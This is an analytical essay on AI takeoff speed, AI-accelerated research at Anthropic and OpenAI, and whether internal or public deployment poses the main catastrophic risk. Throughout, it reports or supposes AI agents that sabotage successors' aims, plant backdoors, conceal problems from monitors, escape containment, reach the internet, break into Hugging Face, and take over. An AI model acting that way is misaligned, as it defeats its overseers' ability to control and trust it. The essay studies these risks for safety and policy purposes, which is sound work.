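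Fast progress also makes released models more dangerous, because the public has less time to prepare for them. If AI advanced at ten times its recent pace, hospitals and regulators that took two years to adapt to a new kind of agent would face 20 years' worth of progress in that time. But slow adaptation would also limit how much work hospitals handed over to any one generation of agents. Fast progress therefore weakens the case that catastrophe will come through gradual dependence on AI, but it does little to reduce the danger of misuse by customers, because an attacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out.

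### When AI research speeds itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research but developers got no more chips. Progress would then have to come from software, by which they mean everything except hardware, including training methods, data and the programs around a model. If software improvements alone made progress faster and faster, they would call it a software intelligence explosion.

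Research would speed up as soon as AI took it over. The computing power that trains a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to rise to many millions within a few years. They estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that so many extra researchers might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find.

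They explain this with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair will need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers will need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair will finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling will take three-quarters as long as the one before.

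Eth and Davidson express the difference as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Each new doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. Each doubling therefore takes the same time as the last when r is 1, less when r is above 1, and more when r is below 1. The table shows the first five doublings if the first takes a month.

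| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 8 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 5 days |
| Total | 300 days | 150 days | 74 days |

With r at 3, the formula gives infinite progress in less than three months. In reality, r would fall as software approached the limits of the chips, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. With r at 0.7, progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with a year of recent progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but still allows an unusually fast year, at a time when AI can already do all of AI research.

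Past progress offers a rough guide to r. In image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, its central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. These figures cover efficiency only. Eth and Davidson raise them to allow for new capabilities and for improvements that multiply one another, for a best guess of about 1 to 4 for AI software. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because the chips are fixed. That range extends well below and above 1, so the model does not settle whether an explosion would happen.

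### Whether computing power would hold research back

They lower the estimate because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. All the historical figures come from years when the supply of computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. If so, millions of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

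Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers might also design better experiments, catch errors before running them, and concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as improving the tools around a model.

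Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are less convinced. Their paper for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), notes that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year. The similar growth rates suggest that experiments matter, but don't show how far clever researchers could do without them. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research itself, so they look at the elasticity of substitution in American manufacturing, which measures how easily labour and machinery replace each other. When it is below 1, adding more of one input soon stops helping unless the other grows too. One estimate for manufacturing is 0.7, and they calculate that at this value a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

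A standard economic formula shows how strong this limit could be. Suppose researchers and experiments start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.7. Ten times as many researchers with the same computing power would multiply research output by only about 2.4, and an unlimited number would multiply it by only about five. But manufacturing may be a poor guide, because a researcher who is short of computing power can still think harder about which experiment to run, while a factory worker without a machine may produce nothing.

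Training time is another possible limit, since a new frontier model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent one. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to train the next model in a third of the time and the rest to make it larger, so each generation could arrive sooner than the last.

### Why companies might turn their computing power inwards

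Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In February 2025, he described how he expected companies to divide their computing power once AI could automate their research. He roughly guessed that OpenAI was then using about a quarter of its computing power to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. After automation, he thought a leading company might use a fifth to run its AI workers, three-fifths for experiments and a fifth for training, which would leave almost nothing for customers.

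Prices would then rise, and only the customers who could pay most, such as high-frequency trading firms, would keep their access. Greenblatt thought that the automation of some other professions might stall or even reverse, because AI companies would outbid everyone else for computing power. He expected this mainly if automation arrived soon and suddenly. If it came slowly, he thought the change would be smoother because companies would have more time to build data centres.

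If Greenblatt is right, fast progress would shift risk towards internal deployment by widening the gap between internal and public models and reducing the number of capable agents working for customers. He also expected it to weaken oversight, because AI systems would write so much of a company's code, so quickly, that misaligned ones could start rogue deployments or plant backdoors in later models. He thought companies could plausibly keep control during early automation if it were somewhat slowed down, but he was much more doubtful that they could once the systems were far beyond human ability.

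Greenblatt's expectation depends on AI research being worth more to the company than serving paying customers. That becomes less likely if progress barely accelerates. His median guess was that progress would become about 20 times as fast for some months or years, but he gave about a one-in-four chance that it would be at most slightly faster. Anthropic expects to use its newest models more than its customers do, which is some early evidence of a shift towards internal use. But it attributes the difference partly to customers' caution, and nothing it has published suggests that its own researchers are taking capacity away from customers.

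### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would probably transform the world before anyone built a system powerful enough to take it over. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has had in modern history.

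Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would still be extremely useful, so people would build and use the weaker version first. Similarly, before any AI could improve itself quickly, earlier systems would already be improving themselves more slowly. He thought history mostly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

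He considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Modest biological differences gave humans enormously more power, so AI might make a similar jump. But evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, while developers try to make every model as useful as they can. He therefore expected AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly than the human brain's did.

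On Christiano's view, external deployment matters more, at least at first. He expects that by the time any model could threaten humanity, weaker ones would already be doing much of the economy's work, and people would have experience of their failures. This argument depends most on weaker AI being useful enough for people to deploy it everywhere. In his essay, Christiano places the main disagreement over takeoff speed in what the world would look like before superintelligent AI arrived, rather than after. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast-takeoff view, later wrote a commentary on the essay, and the two then held a discussion.

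### Erdil and Barnett's broad automation

Erdil and Barnett reach a similar conclusion from economic statistics. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Companies that want to earn money from AI should therefore use it mostly for ordinary work.

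Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI won't be able to replace researchers until it can replace most other workers. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others involved work such as handling samples or running long projects. By the time AI could do all of this, they expect it to have taken over many routine jobs. People would have lived through several waves of disruption, and public opinion would have changed, before AI greatly accelerated science.

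This makes external deployment the main source of risk, if computing power limits research and AI systems acquire the skills needed for research late. The argument about skills is weaker for AI research than for medicine, because AI researchers work mostly on computers and don't handle toxic samples. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude writes most of the company's code suggests that AI companies have automated much of their own work earlier than most other industries.

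Economic value is also a poor measure of danger. If a company used one agent in a thousand to build its next model, that agent would produce little of the economy's income but could affect every later copy of the model. In the online discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the two authors accepted that AI will eventually match or surpass people in virtually all tasks, but denied that this undermines their claim about where most of the value will come from. That seems right, but even if the claim is true, a catastrophe could still be more likely to begin in internal research.

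### Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, hold the position most opposed to the internal view. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which changed the world profoundly but took decades to do so. Their newsletter of the same name later restated the core argument that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. On this view, society has many chances to intervene, and how fast capability grows matters much less than it seems to.

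They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. O'Reilly reports one of their examples of how slow this is. According to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of its paying users were using its reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after the company first released such models.

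Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. They don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because many obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

Their argument implies that external deployment is the main source of catastrophic risk, and it depends mostly on the premise that powerful AI has to spread slowly through society before it can do great harm. But a developer's own use of AI avoids most of the obstacles they describe. The company doesn't need to build a finished product or win over cautious customers, and its staff are unusually skilled at using the technology. If internal deployment counts as deployment, their claim that risk arises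 at deployment is compatible with the view that the most serious risks are internal. If it doesn't count, the attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, though it fell far short of a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI systems without solving alignment, and that doing so does not look especially hard. The incidents of 2026 give mixed evidence, since OpenAI failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face but quickly caught a later escape.

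In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarify that slow adoption does not protect people from misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without reorganising a company or waiting for a regulator. The danger of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They want governments to strengthen society's defences rather than rely on restricting access to models, because rivals, especially states, can match the most advanced capabilities within months.

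This reply still places the main danger outside the developer, but it also weakens the case for ignoring internal agents. A misaligned agent inside a company, like an attacker, would not have to wait for society to adopt it. However, if rivals catch up within months, a company can stay far ahead for long only if its progress accelerates. Without that acceleration, insiders or a misaligned internal model could do less with an exclusive advantage.

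### Why gradual progress does not make internal use safe

A smooth rise in capability can still leave people with little warning. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff depends on economic output, but *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and have little effect on the economy until it was almost powerful enough to transform it. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of the economy and its output quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. Total output would grow by about 6 per cent in the first year, 14 per cent in the second and 42 per cent in the third, and would more than double in the fourth. People watching the economy would have seen little that was extraordinary until the third year.

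Gradual change can also be fast in calendar time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares it to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but very steep. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. He was very uncertain, giving about a 10 per cent chance that the transition would take less than three months and about a 20 per cent chance that it would take more than ten years. Christiano also expected his slow takeoff to last only a few years and warned that people could easily fail to prepare in time.

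An internal agent can also be dangerous without being far more capable than public models, because it may have access to systems that customers' agents can't reach. An agent that writes training code could corrupt a successor even if the company released the same model that afternoon. In that case, slow progress would leave almost no capability gap between internal and public models, but the agent would have the same permissions. The corrupted successor might be less capable than in a fast takeoff, and so less dangerous at first, but customers could come to depend on it over a longer period.

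Slow progress does give a company time to investigate. If a company started using a new model every four months and its staff needed six weeks to look into a sign of sabotage, they could finish before the next model arrived. If models arrived ten times as often, three more would be in use by the time the staff finished, each perhaps built with the help of the last. But time only helps if the staff use it, and OpenAI's staff had about six weeks between the first warnings and the attack on Hugging Face.

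## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Until 2026, outsiders could do little more than guess how much AI was speeding up research inside the companies that build it. The fullest measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. OpenAI's reports on its own agents also describe rapid change, but its models do not seem to be improving twice as fast as before. People still direct the research at both companies.

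### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the analysis. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it could use, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, headcount, spending on agents and gains in training efficiency. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

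The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

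METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. At METR's rate, a four-month wait before release would put Anthropic's best internal model nearly ten points ahead of its public one, if its index is comparable to Epoch's.

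METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this figure very uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A larger model had been one of the more plausible explanations for Mythos's strong results. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted in May that Mythos cost about five times as much, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A company can't keep making jumps of that size at the same rate. METR's finding makes a larger model a poor explanation for the whole year, although METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

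METR also found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months. This is some evidence against Erdil and Barnett's view that computing power would soon hold research back. But METR's understanding of these limits changed several times during the project, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

### How reliable the estimate is

Bot Mutiny reports that different choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the 1.4 figure could be the misleading one.

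The index also measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists this among METR's own caveats, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks further speeds up progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

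Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and expose commercial secrets. The first reason is fair, since wider acceleration would add to the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the cause of the speed-up, which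 is harder to measure than the speed-up itself.

### Anthropic's own lower estimates

In its August public risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

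In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5. These figures are compatible with METR's, since the September figure is a minimum, all of them fall between 1.3 and 3, and METR had scores from newer models. The larger disagreement is about how to describe a number so close to two. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against that policy.

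### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and because an individual's productivity gain differs from the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

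People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in spring 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that they took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown may well be gone, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers and found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects that its staff had such earlier findings in mind.

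Even if the twelvefold gain were accurate, a company's models would not improve 12 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation with an elasticity of 0.7, the gain would multiply research output by only about 2.5. The staff's answers and METR's estimate could therefore both be roughly right.

Records of completed work avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they still have to be interpreted. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. A simple model shows how eight times as much code could mean about twice as much research. It assumes that output depends on coding and other work, with an exponent of one third on coding. If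 other work is unchanged, eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa's inference assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

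Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an account in the Russian technology press.

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
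| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Researchers use agents heavily despite these failures. In October, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

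So far, this has not clearly made OpenAI's models improve much faster. On its internal version of Epoch's index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates since late 2024. Some of the difference may come from using two versions of the index. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, after the Hugging Face attack. The pause may have slowed its models' progress. Still, the contrast with Anthropic is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

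People also supplied most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, researchers on the first stage of training credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring, by contrast, credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

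### Whether agents can lead research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", according to the company's own index, had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model may overrate work that resembles its own. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work Claude has already taken over.

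A July 2026 experiment gives a reason to doubt that. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and firmly rejected both results.

The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them because of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. Automated reviews pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

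Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the results, and may have preferred the approach they took themselves. But Anthropic describes a similar weakness in *When AI builds itself*, published in June. It reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing goals. This also fits the success of Anthropic's agents in Chen and colleagues' study, where people chose the problems and a score showed the agents whether each attempt had worked.

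### Faster research with people in charge, and research without them

Research can become much faster while people remain in charge, but the work they keep limits how fast it can go. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would be twice as fast. If people kept only a tenth of the work, research would be ten times as fast, and no improvement in AI could speed it up further until people gave up some of that tenth. Once AI did everything, only the AI systems and their computing power would limit its speed, and the runaway progress that Eth and Davidson describe would become possible if r were above 1. A doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with AI being a long way from doing research alone. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

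The first premise of the argument about corrupted successors is that agents do work that determines a successor's aims. These measurements mainly support that premise, since agents now help write training code, launch training runs and monitor them. The measurements are not evidence for or against any agent having a lasting misaligned aim.

OpenAI's agents need help with about 71 per cent of the tasks that involve building training and testing environments, so people often have reason to look closely at this work, which shapes the next model, and would still have a chance to catch sabotage there. Agents do far better at monitoring training runs, so researchers have less reason to check that work. An agent that concealed a problem in a training run could mislead researchers even though they were formally in charge.

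People also have less time to review each piece of work as agents do more. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reading the output of 5.7 agent workdays would have about 84 minutes for each. Some of the extra capacity could go into oversight, and OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, partly through hiring. If agents ran the research without people, other agents would have to check it, and they might have the same blind spots or aims as the agents they checked.

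## Whether keeping a model unreleased makes it safer

A developer that doubts a model's safety can keep it from the public until it passes certain tests. If the main danger comes from internal use, those tests come too late, because staff may already have used the model for months. METR raised this objection in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A more recent argument is that delaying a release can increase the danger, since the developer gets further ahead of a public that can't see its models.

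### Withholding release, restricting staff use and stopping training

When a company says it is holding back or pausing, it may have made any of three decisions, which reduce different risks.

| Decision | What it mainly reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding release | Misuse by customers, failures among customers' agents, copying by rivals | Sabotage by internal agents, misuse by insiders, theft |
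| Restricting staff use | Sabotage by internal agents, misuse by insiders | Theft, and escapes during training or tests |
| Stopping training | Escapes during training, the arrival of more dangerous models | Most risks from models that already exist |

A company can make one of these decisions without the others. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios. If a later model was trained on any of that data, Model 2 could influence it even if no customer ever used Model 2. Anthropic also said that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so a model may stay internal for reasons unrelated to danger.

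### The argument against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 note from the AI Futures Project, describes an AI takeover as the end of a repeating cycle. A company deploys a model internally to do AI research and help build a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor. If the successor has both the goal of taking over and the ability to do so, it takes over. Otherwise, the company uses it for AI research and the cycle starts again.

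Although the takeover happens after a release, intervening at that release would be too late because the internal model has already shaped its successor's aims. In *AI 2027*, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by December 2027, although humanity survives until 2030. A test in 2030 would come years too late. The same reasoning applies if the internal model is loyal to a small group of people instead of pursuing its own aims.

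Delaying release also widens the gap between internal and public models. The public then has less time to understand new capabilities and react to them, and fewer people share the power that the best models give. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker models. The AI Futures author accepts that giving a model to selected researchers, officials and businesses would provide some of the benefits of release, but thinks most of them require full public release.

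The argument's claim about successors' aims requires an internal model with a lasting misaligned aim or a secret loyalty, and there is little evidence that any such model exists. The claim about the gap doesn't depend on such a model. Even if every model did what its developer wanted, the developer would still decide who else could use it. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls this "a new form of power".

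### Whether a company could keep a dangerous model inside

The AI Futures author concedes that a model needs more capability to take over from inside a company than it would after release. Customers would connect a released model to their own systems, while an internal one would have to get past its developer's controls first. A company could therefore try to keep a dangerous model inside indefinitely. The author expects this to fail for four reasons:

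- The model may appear safe, so nobody sees a reason to hold it back.
- It may foresee what people will do to restrain it, and outmanoeuvre them in the argument over its release.
- Competition and the model's usefulness will push the company to release it.
- It may escape, or thieves may take its weights.

The first two reasons assume a model much better at deception and strategy than the ones METR examined in early 2026. For a weaker model, withholding release could work for some time. Commercial pressure and theft don't depend on these skills, so they could make the plan fail much earlier.

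### What a delay can achieve, and for how long

Delaying release works best against misuse in the short term. The AI Futures author agrees that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk at first. The author is less sure of the effect over roughly one to five years, because defenders also learn from public use and a long delay may end in a sudden jump that nobody has prepared for.

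How much delaying a model's release helps against cyberattacks depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access repair half of the remaining flaws each month. The first month of delay would remove 500 flaws, while the fourth would remove only about 63 and leave about 63 unrepaired. If a rival released an equally capable model after those four months, waiting longer would achieve very little. If the developer neither reported the flaws nor gave defenders access, the delay would only postpone the attacks.

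Biological weapons differ from cyberattacks because society can't fix its vulnerabilities to them in a few months. According to the AI Futures piece, attackers probably have a larger advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much. If those refusals hold, releasing the model might be nearly as safe as withholding it. But persistent users have already found ways around such safeguards, which favours a longer delay before releasing a model that could help someone build a much worse pathogen.

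Withholding a model also denies it to competitors, who could use it to automate their own research or train on its answers. The AI Futures author calls such use by competitors plausibly the biggest drawback of release, since it would bring dangerous models sooner and shrink the leading developer's advantage. Safeguards may reduce this risk. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. But competitors can still train on the answers every customer sees, and OpenAI warns that even harmless coding answers may teach a model skills useful for attacks.

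Withholding a model is therefore easiest to justify for weeks or months, as a way to limit misuse and copying. Over years, the case for release is stronger, as a way to keep power from concentrating and to prepare the public. Faster AI research would strengthen that case, because each month of delay would then widen the gap between internal and public models by more.

A working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) favours something close to the policy that the AI Futures author fears. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts benefits and harms to particular people, and concludes that under many assumptions the best course is to reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If staff use the new system during the pause to build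 a still more capable one, the pause protects customers while the danger inside the company grows.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

The AI Futures author would reverse the usual order for models that can do nearly all of AI research, with companies releasing them to the public before using them for their own AI research. Customers and outside researchers could then find a model's faults before it influenced a successor. METR relied partly on such evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, although public use might not reveal a hidden aim or a rare trigger.

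Releasing first would also expose customers to failures that staff might otherwise have found, as OpenAI's staff did with its long-running model. The AI Futures author responds that companies should try a model in lower-stakes settings before they let it do AI research. Staff could, for example, use it for ordinary office work before its release. The commercial obstacle is larger, because a company would give its rivals a powerful research tool before using it for its own research. The author adds that a model too dangerous to deploy either internally or externally might also be too dangerous to train.

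Anthropic has adopted a much weaker rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, notes that alignment, security and safety research are exempt, and that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

Because of that exemption, a misaligned model could do alignment research from its first day. This is the work that most directly determines a successor's aims. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, wrote training data to improve the behaviour of a stronger model. The rule gives staff two weeks to study a new model before using it to speed up capability research, but it offers little protection against sabotage of a successor's alignment.

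### What companies held back in 2026

Anthropic delayed only the public release of Claude Mythos. Staff had a first version from 24 February, and a limited group of outside partners had access through Project Glasswing. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The AI Futures author would have preferred a release soon after training, because Mythos did not seem to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. The delay may still have prevented serious cyberattacks far short of a global catastrophe, but it did not reduce the risks from Anthropic's own use of the model.

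OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can interrupt the session. The user then decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out.

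On 20 July OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access, but its agents had meanwhile broken into Hugging Face during a security test. Restricting what staff can do with one model doesn't contain agents that are being trained or tested.

OpenAI's later pauses addressed those settings. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. IT之家 reports that after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Withholding a release would not have reduced the danger in either case, because no customer was involved.

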